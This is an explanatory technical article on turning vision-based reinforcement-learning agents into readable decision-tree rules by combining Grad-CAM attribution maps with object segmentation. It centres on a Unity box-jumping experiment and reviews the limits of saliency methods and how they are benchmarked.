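# Rule extraction from vision-based agents using attribution maps and decision-tree surrogates

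## Vision-based agents, attribution maps and surrogate trees

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if–then statements that a person can read. This is difficult for vision-based agents, programs that choose their actions from images, because their inputs are grids of colour values and the weights that turn these into actions, such as a left turn, are not labelled with what they represent. One family of methods works with objects instead of colours. It computes which parts of an image influenced the agent's action, uses object labels to identify what those parts contain, and fits a decision tree that predicts the action from the result.

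In *On Explainability of Reinforcement Learning-Based Machine Learning Agents*, Hachaj and Piekarczyk (2025) developed a method of this kind and tried it on agents in a small simulated world. They wanted to check whether an agent's decisions depend on the expected objects, and to catch erratic behaviour that might come from biased data, a badly designed reward or poor generalisation.

### The Unity task

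Hachaj and Piekarczyk built their scene in the Unity game engine and trained the agents with Unity's ML-Agents toolkit. The scene contains a green floor, a blue sky and a blue box with a gold cylinder rotating on top. The agent has to find the box, jump onto it and collect the cylinder. It fails if it runs out of time or strays too far from the cylinder. Everything visible belongs to one of four classes: Ground, Sky, Platform (the box) and Collectible (the cylinder).

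The agent's only source of information about the scene is a colour camera. The Unity ML-Agents documentation page *ML-Agents Theory* warns against confusing an observation, such as the camera image, with the state of the environment. The state covers the entire scene, while the observation includes only the information that reaches the agent. For example, when the box is behind the agent, the image shows only floor and sky.

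At every step, the agent's network produces three separate action outputs. One selects forward, backward or stop; another selects left, right or no turn; and the third selects jump or stay on the ground. Together they allow eighteen combinations.

### From image to action

At a camera resolution of 128×128, the image is a block of 3×128×128 numbers, with one grid each for red, green and blue. The first layers of the network are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarser grid with high values where the local pattern resembles the filter. The smaller of the two networks in the experiment has 16 filters of 8×8 in its first layer and 32 filters of 4×4 in its second, which produ 32 feature maps of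 14×14 cells. Feature maps preserve position, so a cell at the top left of a map corresponds to the top left of the image.

The network then flattens the feature maps into a list of 6,272 numbers and passes them to fully connected layers, where each unit computes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. These layers have 16 units each, and their units no longer correspond to locations in the image. Each action output uses the last 16 values to compute one score per option, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, for example 0.1 for left, 0.2 for right and 0.7 for no turn. Even this small network has about 112,000 adjustable weights, and reading them individually would not explain its decisions.

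The network learns by reinforcement learning, without being given the right action for each image. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, with the goal of maximizing its accumulated reward. The agent learns a policy, which maps its observations to actions.

The training algorithm in the Unity experiment was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the toolkit's default. PPO collects experience with the current policy and then adjusts the weights so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable. Because a single oversized adjustment can spoil a policy, the algorithm limits the size of each one. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be an estimate of how much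 better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where the clip function cuts r off at the two limits. This, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, removes the incentive to push r outside the interval. Unity's *Training Configuration File* gives 0.2 as the default for ε. At that setting, if the old policy jumped with probability 0.50 in some situation and the jump paid off, the update gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.60.

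Hachaj and Piekarczyk trained twelve agents, one for each pairing of two network designs with six camera resolutions (48×48, 56×56, 64×64, 96×96, 128×128 and 192×192 pixels). The "Simple" design has two convolutional layers. The "Nature" design has three and comes from a 2015 article in the journal Nature about a network that learned to play 49 video games. Both designs are built into ML-Agents. All twelve agents reached a 100% success rate within 1.5 million units of training. The article's text calls these units episodes, but they are probably steps, each consisting of one observation and one action, because the axis of its training curve counts steps and ML-Agents also measures training length in steps.

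The twelve agents appeared to behave much alike. They rotated until the box came into view, moved towards it and jumped at the right moment. Neither observing them nor measuring their success rate shows what in the image triggers the jump. It could be the box filling the lower part of the view or the floor disappearing from it, and the two tend to happen together in this scene.

### Why a tree on pixels fails

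In a decision tree for an agent, each internal node compares one quantity with a threshold to choose one of two branches, and each leaf holds an action. A rule is the chain of tests from the root to one leaf, together with the action at that leaf. An invented example for the Unity agent is "if the box covers more than 40% of the lower part of the view and floor covers less than 30% of that part, jump."

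A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the decisions of a complex one, for instance a tree that copies the Unity agent's choices between jumping and staying on the ground. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Trees have remained the most common surrogates for agents as well. In a survey of more than 250 papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 34 works that fit a surrogate to an agent's policy, 17 of which use a decision tree.

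The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it makes the same choice as the original model. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues define it in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* as s′/s, where s is the number of samples and s′ is the number on which the rules and the model agree. A tree that picks the agent's action in 950 out of 1,000 frames has a fidelity of 0.95. Fidelity does not measure competence, so a surrogate that copies a poor agent without error still scores 1. Hachaj and Piekarczyk report an "accuracy" for their trees, but this figure is a fidelity because they compare the trees' outputs with the network's own decisions.

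Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, call fidelity arguably the most important property of an explanation, since a surrogate cannot explain outputs it fails to reproduce. But fidelity measures only whether the outputs agree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that a surrogate can match a model almost perfectly while using quite different features, and prefers the term "summaries of predictions" to "explanations".

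None of this requires images, and the plain recipe breaks down when the input is an image. A picture of 48×48 pixels, the smallest in the Unity experiment, has 2,304 pixels, or 6,912 numbers in colour. A tree could split on these numbers, but a test such as "the blue value in row 31, column 17 is above 0.4" means nothing to a reader, and a slight turn of the camera would move the same box onto other pixels and so onto other tests. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. An image has far more pixels than that, and a single pixel has no meaning apart from its neighbours. A readable tree needs fewer quantities, each meaningful on its own.

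### Why an attribution map fails alone

An attribution map, or saliency map, is a grid of scores that indicate how much each part of an image influenced a chosen output. In an example that Saulières reproduces from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent moves right, and the map marks Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right. The survey groups the methods for agents into those that build an attention mechanism into the network (15 works), those that alter parts of the image and record how the agent's output changes (10), and those that trace gradients back from the output (7). Grad-CAM, the method used in the Unity experiment, is gradient-based and computes its map from the last convolutional layer, the last layer that preserves spatial position.

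An attribution map shows where in an image to look, but it contains only scores, not object names. A person has to lay it over the image and judge that a bright patch is, for example, a box. Each map also covers only one frame, so a thousand frames give a thousand maps but no rule that holds across them.

The more serious problem is that an attribution map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In Rudin's example, an image classifier's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph, although only one of the labels makes sense. Boutay and colleagues make the same complaint about handwritten digits, where heatmaps tend to highlight the digit's strokes whichever class one asks about. For the Unity agent, a bright patch over the box would fit "jump, because the box is close" and "stay on the ground, because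 the box is still too far away" equally well.

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel with the class of object it belongs to, so a pixel on the gold cylinder is labeled Collectible and one on the floor is labeled Ground. In a simulator, the engine can provide these labels directly, while real camera footage requires a second trained model. A program can then add up how much of the attribution in a given part of the image falls on each class. These sums give the decision tree features to split on that a reader can understand.

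Saulières classifies attribution maps and surrogate trees as different kinds of explanation, because attribution maps explain one action in one situation while surrogate trees describe a whole policy. The Unity method combines them by using attribution maps as training data for the surrogate trees.

### Pedagogical, decompositional and eclectic extraction

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle drew up the standard classification of rule extraction in 1995. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists its five criteria: the language of the rules, their quality, the computation required, portability across network architectures, and translucency, which is how much a technique uses the network's interior. Of the five, translucency has remained in use, and Boutay and colleagues used its three categories in December 2025.

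Pedagogical techniques treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and learn rules from the pairs, as TREPAN does. They don't use the weights, so they work on any model. Decompositional techniques derive rules for individual hidden and output units and combine them into rules for the network. Ras and colleagues mention a 2016 version for deep networks that extracts rules layer by layer and merges them at the end. The computation that decompositional techniques require often grows exponentially, according to Boutay and colleagues. Eclectic techniques use "knowledge about the internal architecture and/or weight vectors" to assist an algorithm that learns symbolic rules, according to Andrews and his co-authors, as quoted by Ras and colleagues.

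By that definition, the Unity method is eclectic. Its tree learns from pairs of inputs and decisions, as in pedagogical techniques, but the attribution map that weights the inputs requires gradients from inside the network. The method therefore applies only to networks with an identifiable last convolutional layer. Hachaj and Piekarczyk also test an unweighted variant, the Naive Method, which counts every pixel equally. This variant is pedagogical because it uses nothing from inside the network. Comparing the two methods shows how much difference the attribution map makes.

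The trees for the Unity agent do not fit the old categories perfectly. When the makers of TREPAN first described the pedagogical approach in 1994, the rules used the same input features as the network. The Unity agent's trees do not, with or without the attribution map. The network receives colours, while the tree receives object classes from the simulator, so a rule about Platform and Ground uses terms for which the network may have no equivalent.

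### The procedure in brief

The method runs the trained agent and records its camera images, its actions and the class of every pixel. For each Unity agent, the recording covered 1,000 consecutive frames. For every frame and action output, the method computes an attribution map and enlarges it to the size of the image. It then divides the image into a grid of at most three by three regions with compass names such as North or SouthEast. Within each region, it calculates each class's share of the attribution-weighted pixels, which gives region-class features such as South_Platform. Finally, it fits a separate decision tree for each action output to predict the agent's choice from these features, reads the tree's paths as rules, and measures fidelity on held-out frames.

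## How an attribution map is computed and where it misleads

In the Unity method, the attribution map determines how much each pixel counts towards the features of the decision tree, so an error in the map carries over into the rules. Hachaj and Piekarczyk compute these maps with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the technique for image classification, to find the regions of a picture that matter for a label such as "dog", and calls the result a "coarse localization map". For an agent, the options of an action output, such as "jump" and "stay on the ground", take the place of the labels.

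### Grad-CAM step by step

Suppose the agent has just jumped. Its network computed a score y for "jump", and its last convolutional layer produced K feature maps, each a grid of n×m cells. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell. The gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the rate at which y changes as the value in row i and column j of the k-th feature map increases, with the rest of the layer held fixed. A small increase in that value would raise the score for jumping if the gradient is positive and lower it if the gradient is negative.

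The second step averages the gradients of each feature map into a single weight:

wₖ = (1/(n·m)) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The third step multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results cell by cell. The fourth replaces negative sums with zero, and the fifth rescales the grid to the range from 0 to 1:

M = Scale( max(0, Σₖ wₖ·Aᵏ) )

The table shows the calculation for an invented example with two filters and 2×2 feature maps. The gradients average 0.3 for the first filter and −0.2 for the second, so the weighted sum is 0.3 times the first feature map minus 0.2 times the second.

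| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1, feature map | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Filter 1, gradients | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Filter 2, feature map | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter 2, gradients | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −0.6 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| After the cut at zero | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| After rescaling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The bottom-left cell comes out as the most influential. The top-left cell had a sum of −0.6, which suggests that it counted against the jump, but after the cut it looks the same as a cell with no influence. Rescaling also removes the absolute size of each cell's influence. If every gradient in the table were a hundred times smaller, the final map would be identical, so brightness shows a cell's influence relative to others in the same frame and cannot be compared between frames.

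The map also depends on which output is chosen as y. The same frame gives different maps for "jump" and "stay on the ground", and a map computed for the agent's chosen option can leak that choice into the tree's inputs. The map also changes depending on whether y is an option's raw score or its softmax probability, because the probability also rises when another option's score falls.

### The size of the map

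A Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. That number depends on the image size, the filter sizes and the strides, a stride being the number of positions a filter moves between one multiplication and the next. Without padding at the edges, a layer turns a side of length s into

⌊(s − filter size) / stride⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Both Unity designs begin with filters of 8×8 and 4×4, and "Nature" adds a third layer of 3×3. Hachaj and Piekarczyk do not print the strides, but strides of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the 14×14 cells of "Simple" at a camera resolution of 128×128. They give "Nature" 12×12 cells in each of 64 feature maps, which matches the 9,216 numbers in its flattened list.

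At 48×48, the first layer yields ⌊40/4⌋ + 1 = 11 cells per side and the second yields ⌊7/2⌋ + 1 = 4, so "Simple" has 4×4 maps. The third layer of "Nature" reduces the 4 cells per side to 2, so that agent's maps are 2×2, the same size as the grid in the worked example. The article's discussion lists one map size per resolution without identifying the network.

| Camera resolution | "Simple", calculated | "Nature", calculated | Size listed in the article |
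|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4×4 | 2×2 | 4×4 |
| 56×56 | 5×5 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
| 64×64 | 6×6 | 4×4 | 6×6 |
| 96×96 | 10×10 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
| 128×128 | 14×14 | 12×12 | 12×12 |
| 192×192 | 22×22 | 20×20 | 20×20 |

The list matches "Simple" up to 96×96 and "Nature" from 128×128 onwards, so it probably mixes the two designs. This makes the "Nature" maps at low resolutions look finer than they are.

The Unity method enlarges the map to cover the image by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each cell's value into a block of pixels. For "Nature" at 48×48, each block measures 24×24 pixels, but each cell depends on a 36×36 patch because the filters overlap. The left-hand cells depend on pixel columns 1 to 36 and the right-hand cells on columns 9 to 44, while their values are copied into columns 1 to 24 and 25 to 48. If the gold cylinder appears in column 30, it can affect the left-hand cells,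 but that influence will appear on the map in columns 1 to 24. The last four columns also receive a weight, although they don't affect any cell.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025) argue in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that this overlap between patches shifts attention masks away from the objects they should mark. They derive a formula for this shift, which is zero when the stride equals the filter size and the patches no longer overlap. Every stride in the Unity networks is smaller than its filter, so their patches do overlap.

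### What averaging the gradients hides

Grad-CAM has a second fault that a finer grid would not fix. Its averaging step can make it highlight places the network did not use, as Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

Suppose a filter has the value 3 in two cells. The gradient is +1 in the first cell, which supports the jump, and −1 in the second, which opposes it. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by the average gradient, which is 0, so the filter disappears from the map even though it affects the score in both cells.

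Averaging can also make the map highlight the wrong cell. If two cells have gradients of +3 and −1 and values of 1 and 4, the average gradient is +1, so Grad-CAM gives the cells 1 and 4. The second cell is brighter even though it opposes the jump.

HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the average. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the filters:

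Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ,

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the first example this gives +3 and −3, and in the second +3 and −4. After the cut at zero, only the first cell remains in either case, as it should.

The fault could matter a lot for an agent that steers. If a filter in the Unity network responds to the blue box, a box on the left should raise the score for "turn left" and a box on the right should lower it. The filter's gradients would then be positive on one side of the grid and negative on the other, and their average could be close to zero. Grad-CAM would then give the filter little weight, even though the agent uses it to choose which way to turn. The jump output is less prone to this problem because a nearby box favours jumping wherever it stands in the lower part of the view.

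Draelos and Carin measured this error on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs showing 20 classes of object. In the two networks they used, the cell-by-cell products are exactly the terms that make up the score, so they took those products as the true locations. The average distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the true ones ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across classes and networks, with 0 being a perfect match. HiResCAM's distance is 0 by construction. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had recognised lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs.

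Grad-CAM's maps can nevertheless look more convincing. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps found Grad-CAM's larger, smoother and more focused on the named object for most classes. On one of the two networks, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped more with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1%. Draelos and Carin warn against treating such overlap as a sign of correctness, since the map for a network that recognises trains by their tracks should highlight the tracks.

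### Which networks the HiResCAM guarantee covers

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raise the score, provided that the network ends in a single fully connected layer and HiResCAM uses the last convolutional layer. The score is then a weighted sum of the cells plus a constant, y = w·A + b, where A is the flattened list of all cells and w holds one weight per cell. The gradient for each cell is its weight, so the product of gradient and value equals what that cell adds to the score.

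Grad-CAM is just as reliable when one of these networks averages each feature map into one number before its single fully connected layer, as the widely used ResNet and DenseNet do. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it, and the two methods produce identical maps.

The Unity agents fall outside both groups. They have four fully connected layers, counting the output layer, between their last feature maps and each action score, with non-linear functions between the layers. A gradient in such a network is only the slope at the current values. If a unit in a later layer is on a flat stretch of its curve, small changes in the cells that feed it have almost no effect, so their gradients are close to zero. Removing the whole box from the view might still push the unit off the flat stretch and change the action. Draelos and Carin say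 that neither method has a guarantee for networks of this kind. Using HiResCAM on the Unity agents would therefore remove the averaging error but would not prove the maps correct.

This makes the example maps in the Unity article hard to interpret. Hachaj and Piekarczyk show twelve, covering two camera images and the "Simple" agents at all six resolutions. By their description, the brightest area covers the whole box or cylinder in three maps, part of the target in two, and the target with some of its surroundings in six. In the last map, from the 48×48 agent, it covers only the surroundings. That agent may have judged its position by the floor around the box, but the map's 4×4 cells or the averaged gradients could also have put the influence in the wrong place.

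### Altering the image instead

Perturbation methods need no gradients, because they alter the image and compare the network's outputs. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a method of this kind for agents that play 1980s video games. It blurs a small round area of the current frame and scores that area by

S = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π(I) is the list of raw scores for all actions on the original frame and π(I′) the same list on the blurred one. They computed a score for every fifth pixel in each direction. For their frames of 80×80 pixels, that means 256 extra runs of the network per frame, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

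Their best-known finding is about an agent playing Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. In the maps, the agent's output depended on almost nothing but its own paddle as the ball approached, not even on the ball. Once the agent had made the winning shot, only the ball was important. This suggested that the agent was not luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top, as Greydanus and colleagues had thought from watching it play.

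Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent exploited the predictable movements of the ball and opponent and had overfitted to that opponent. This is plausible, but the map alone can't establish it. The agent's network had a memory of earlier frames, which blurring the current frame didn't change, so the agent may have followed the ball from memory. Testing the explanation would require an intervention, such as changing the ball's path.

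They also tested the maps on agents given a planted cue. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that showed the expert's most likely action. Control agents received random hint pixels. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but in all three games the maps showed that the first group relied on the hints. When 31 students compared an agent from each group in Breakout, the share who correctly picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% once they saw the maps.

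The way a perturbation method alters the image limits what it can find. Blurring, for example, does not change an area of uniform colour. In the Unity scene, which has a plain floor and sky, a blur-based map would mainly highlight edges, even if the agent relied heavily on the extent of the floor.

The score S also combines the changes for all actions. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that it therefore highlights things that have nothing to do with the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen changes the value of every move, so the queen appears important for a bishop move in which it plays no part. Their method, SARFA, asks two questions about each alteration. The first is how much the probability of the chosen action falls, a quantity they call Δp. The second is whether the probabilities of the other actions keep their proportions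 to one another. SARFA measures that with K = 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. K is 1 if the proportions stay the same and approaches 0 as they diverge. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the Unity agent gives "left" a probability of 0.1, "right" 0.2 and "no turn" 0.7. Altering one patch changes these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The probability of "no turn", the chosen option, falls by 0.3, and "right" is still twice as likely as "left", so K is 1 and SARFA gives the patch a score of 0.46. Altering another patch changes the original probabilities to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. SARFA gives this patch a score of 0 because the probability of "no turn" is unchanged. The method of Greydanus and colleagues would give it a positive score because the agent's preference between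 the two turns has reversed.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on forty chess players, who solved 56.7% of puzzles without a map, 72.4% with SARFA's maps and 40.8% with maps from the older method. This is good evidence that SARFA's maps help chess players, but weaker evidence that they explain the chess program's moves, since a map can point a player to the right pieces without reflecting how the program chose its move.

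### Relevance propagation, learned masks and built-in attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the chosen action's score and divides it among the units of the layer below, repeating this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In the basic version, each unit's share, called its relevance, is proportional to its contribution. If two inputs contributed 4 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 10, they receive 8 and 2. On a large image, this can spread relevance thinly over many pixels. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) adapts the method to agents by using an "argmax" rule, which passes relevance only to the largest contributor. In the example, the first input would receive all 10. The resulting maps mark smaller areas and are quicker to compare across many frames, but they leave out the smaller contributors.

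Another approach trains a second network to draw the map. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) introduce VisionMask, which takes a frame and produces one mask per action, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent stays fixed while VisionMask learns to keep the pixels that lead the agent to the chosen action and to hide the rest behind a background colour. The hidden pixels, shown on their own, should leave the agent undecided between its actions, and another term in the training objective keeps the mask small. In one frame from Super Mario Bros., the mask marked a carnivorous plant, and when Zuo and colleagues removed the plant, the agent jumped right instead of moving left.

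VisionMask was compared with five other methods on two common scores. To compute the insertion score, a program starts with a fully hidden image and uncovers the pixels in order of importance according to the map. It plots the probability of the agent's original action at each step, and the score is the area under the curve. A high score is better because a good map restores the action early. To compute the deletion score, the program starts with the full image and removes the most important pixels first. A low score is better because the action should quickly lose its probability.

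| Method | Mario, insertion / deletion | Enduro, insertion / deletion | Seaquest, insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.2 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 36.3 | 21.4 / 14.3 |
| RISE | 38.0 / 18.9 | 39.1 / 37.6 | 29.0 / 8.1 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 20.2 / 56.4 | 33.3 / 34.6 | 7.9 / 14.4 |
| SARFA | 21.4 / 55.6 | 33.4 / 33.3 | 8.7 / 7.6 |
| Explainer | 49.0 / 23.6 | 33.1 / 34.2 | 30.0 / 13.4 |
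| VisionMask | 67.6 / 20.4 | 41.2 / 32.9 | 34.3 / 6.4 |

All figures are percentages. LIME hides combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the agent's responses. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the agent's score under that mask. Explainer is an earlier method that learns a mask, designed for image classifiers. VisionMask has the best result in every column except deletion on Mario, where RISE does better.

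Part of VisionMask's lead may come from the test, because its training already rewards masks that preserve the agent's action when the other pixels are hidden, which is close to what the insertion score measures. The colour that replaces hidden pixels also affects the scores. When Zuo and colleagues used black instead of the background colour on Mario, VisionMask's insertion score fell from 67.5 to 51.7, while its deletion score improved from 20.4 to 16.8.

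The Interpretable Feature Extractor of Pham and Cangelosi makes the map part of the agent, whereas the methods so far explain an agent after training. Its first convolutional layers have strides equal to their filter sizes, so each cell of their output corresponds to its own patch of the image. The network then computes one attention weight per cell, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies the features by these weights before passing them to ordinary layers with overlapping filter windows. When Pham and Cangelosi trained it on 57 Atari games, it performed about as well as a conventional network with attention. They judged by eye that the maps were clear and accurately placed in all 57.

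Such a mask avoids the displacement described earlier, but it can't explain an existing agent, so the Unity agents would have to be redesigned and retrained. The network also computes only one mask per frame for all its decisions, so a tree for jumping and a tree for turning would receive the same weights. The later layers can still use a highlighted cell in any way, or hardly use it at all.

### How to test a map

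A simple way to detect a bad map is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. After each replacement they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so there was no real connection between image and label to explain.

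Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from both failed methods barely changed when the weights became random. They looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using a network.

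How clearly Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used several, and on one, the structural similarity index, Grad-CAM's maps for a large image classifier stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods. Passing also does not rule out the averaging error. The average of the gradients depends on the learned weights, so the map changes when the weights change, whether or not it marked the right place to begin with.

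Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the result. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because its maps picked out the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random network. The paper accepts that a map should depend on the model, and researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier.

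Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five perturbation methods on agents playing four Atari games, using 1,000 frames from each game. In the randomised-weights test, most methods' maps changed as they should, but those from the method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action. Replacing that method's blur with black patches made no real difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions largely solved the problem, which supports the objection that Puri and colleagues had raised.

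No method had the best insertion scores overall. Huber and colleagues measured the agent's estimate of how good its situation was and its preference for the chosen action over the others. SARFA was usually best for the preference, and a simple method that covers patches with black was often best for the estimate, but only when the test also hid pixels with black. When the test filled them with random colours, all the methods did poorly on the preference. In two games, Frostbite and Space Invaders, maps made of random numbers scored higher than every method.

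Even on the same game, Ms. Pac-Man, the two benchmarks rank RISE and SARFA in opposite order. Zuo and colleagues gave RISE an insertion score of 45.7 and SARFA 15.6. Huber and colleagues, who measured the preference for the chosen action and filled hidden pixels with black, gave SARFA 1.70 and RISE 0.21. The studies used agents trained with different algorithms, measured different things and hid pixels differently, so a ranking from one study can't be applied to another agent without repeating the test.

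Neither benchmark includes Grad-CAM. Hachaj and Piekarczyk measured how well their trees reproduce the agents' actions, but ran neither a randomised-weights test nor an insertion test on the maps. The best evidence that Grad-CAM's maps depend on what a network has learned therefore comes from image classifiers.

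## Grouping pixels into objects

A rule built on an attribution map alone would read "jump if the lower middle of the view has a high score", which tells a reader very little. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with an object class, so the rule can refer to an object, such as a box, instead.

A rule can include only what the list of classes covers. The Unity scene has only four classes, so no rule can include the box's front edge or the agent's distance from it, even if the network responds to exactly those things. Classes also merge objects of the same kind. This makes no difference in a scene with one box and one cylinder, but Space Invaders has rows of identical aliens, and the class "alien" doesn't show which one mattered. Telling them apart requires instance segmentation, which gives each object its own mask (the set of pixels it covers).

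*Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018) offers some evidence that objects are the right unit. Sundar added noise, computed to change a trained agent's action, to frames from two Atari games, Freeway and Space Invaders. When the noise was limited to a lower strength, it changed only pixels belonging to objects. This suggests that the agents' outputs were most sensitive to the objects, but both games have plain backgrounds and Sundar shows only one frame of each.

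### Labels from the simulator

Hachaj and Piekarczyk take their labels from the simulator. A game engine tracks every object in order to draw it, so it can output a class for each pixel along with the image. Other simulators provide similar labels. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) reads object names and bounding boxes (the rectangles that enclose objects) from VizDoom, a first-person shooter, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses the automatic labels of the physics simulator MuJoCo.

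Labels of this kind have no recognition errors, but they may separate parts of the scene that the network treats alike. In the Unity scene, the sky and the box are both blue. If the network simply responded to blue, the labels would divide its attribution between Sky and Platform, and the rules would suggest a distinction that the network doesn't make.

The researcher must also decide how finely to divide the scene. For one MuJoCo task, in which a simulated person parks a remote-controlled car, Beylier and colleagues defined four levels of detail. The coarsest has one class each for the person, the car, the target and the controller. A finer one separates the thumb from the forearm and the wheels from the car's body, and the finest labels every geometric shape in the model. They advise caution at the finest level, because an attribution map may be too coarse to separate such small parts.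 The same problem arises for the Unity agents at low camera resolutions, where a single cell of the Grad-CAM map can cover the cylinder and part of the box.

### Templates, motion and game memory

Without an engine that supplies labels, a program has to find the objects itself. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) used template matching on Atari games. A person prepares a small picture of each kind of object, and the program slides this template across the frame and marks an object wherever the patch underneath is similar enough. This produces one grid per kind of object, with 1 on the object's pixels and 0 everywhere else. Iyer and colleagues also trained agents that received these grids as input alongside the colours. For those agents, unlike the Unity agents, the explanation and the network use the same classes.

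Templates take manual work for every object in every game. They also have a fixed size and orientation, which suits old video games that draw an object with the same few pixels each time. But the Unity box looks larger as the agent approaches, and its shape in the image changes with the viewing angle.

Sundar replaced the templates with an algorithm that starts from single pixels and merges neighbouring areas if the difference in intensity between them is small compared with the differences inside them. The algorithm needs no preparation for a new game, but it does not name the areas it finds. It also merges any area smaller than five pixels into a neighbour, which could erase a tiny object.

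Motion is another cue, since the pixels of one object usually move together. Goel, Weng and Poupart (2018), in *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes two consecutive frames and predicts 20 masks, a shift for each mask, and one shift for the camera. The predicted movement of the pixel in row i and column j is

Fᵢⱼ = Σₖ Mᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾·tₖ + c,

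where M⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th mask, with values between 0 and 1, tₖ is its shift, and c is the camera's shift. The network uses these movements to reconstruct the first frame from the second, and it learns by reducing the error of the reconstruction. Its training data were 100,000 frames of random play, with no labels at all.

The masks that came out often differed from what a person would call an object:

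- In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, the network split the paddle into a left and a right part and ignored the middle. The paddle has a uniform colour, so a small movement changes only the pixels at its ends.
- In Space Invaders, many aliens move in formation, and the network merged them into a single object.
- In Beam Rider, it segmented beams of light that are mere decoration and missed the much smaller enemies.

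The method also misses anything that stands still, so Goel and colleagues gave their agent a second, ordinary network for static objects. The method would suit the Unity scene poorly, since the floor, the sky and the box never move and only the cylinder rotates. Most movement in the image comes from the agent's camera, and a single shift can't describe how the box grows as the agent walks towards it.

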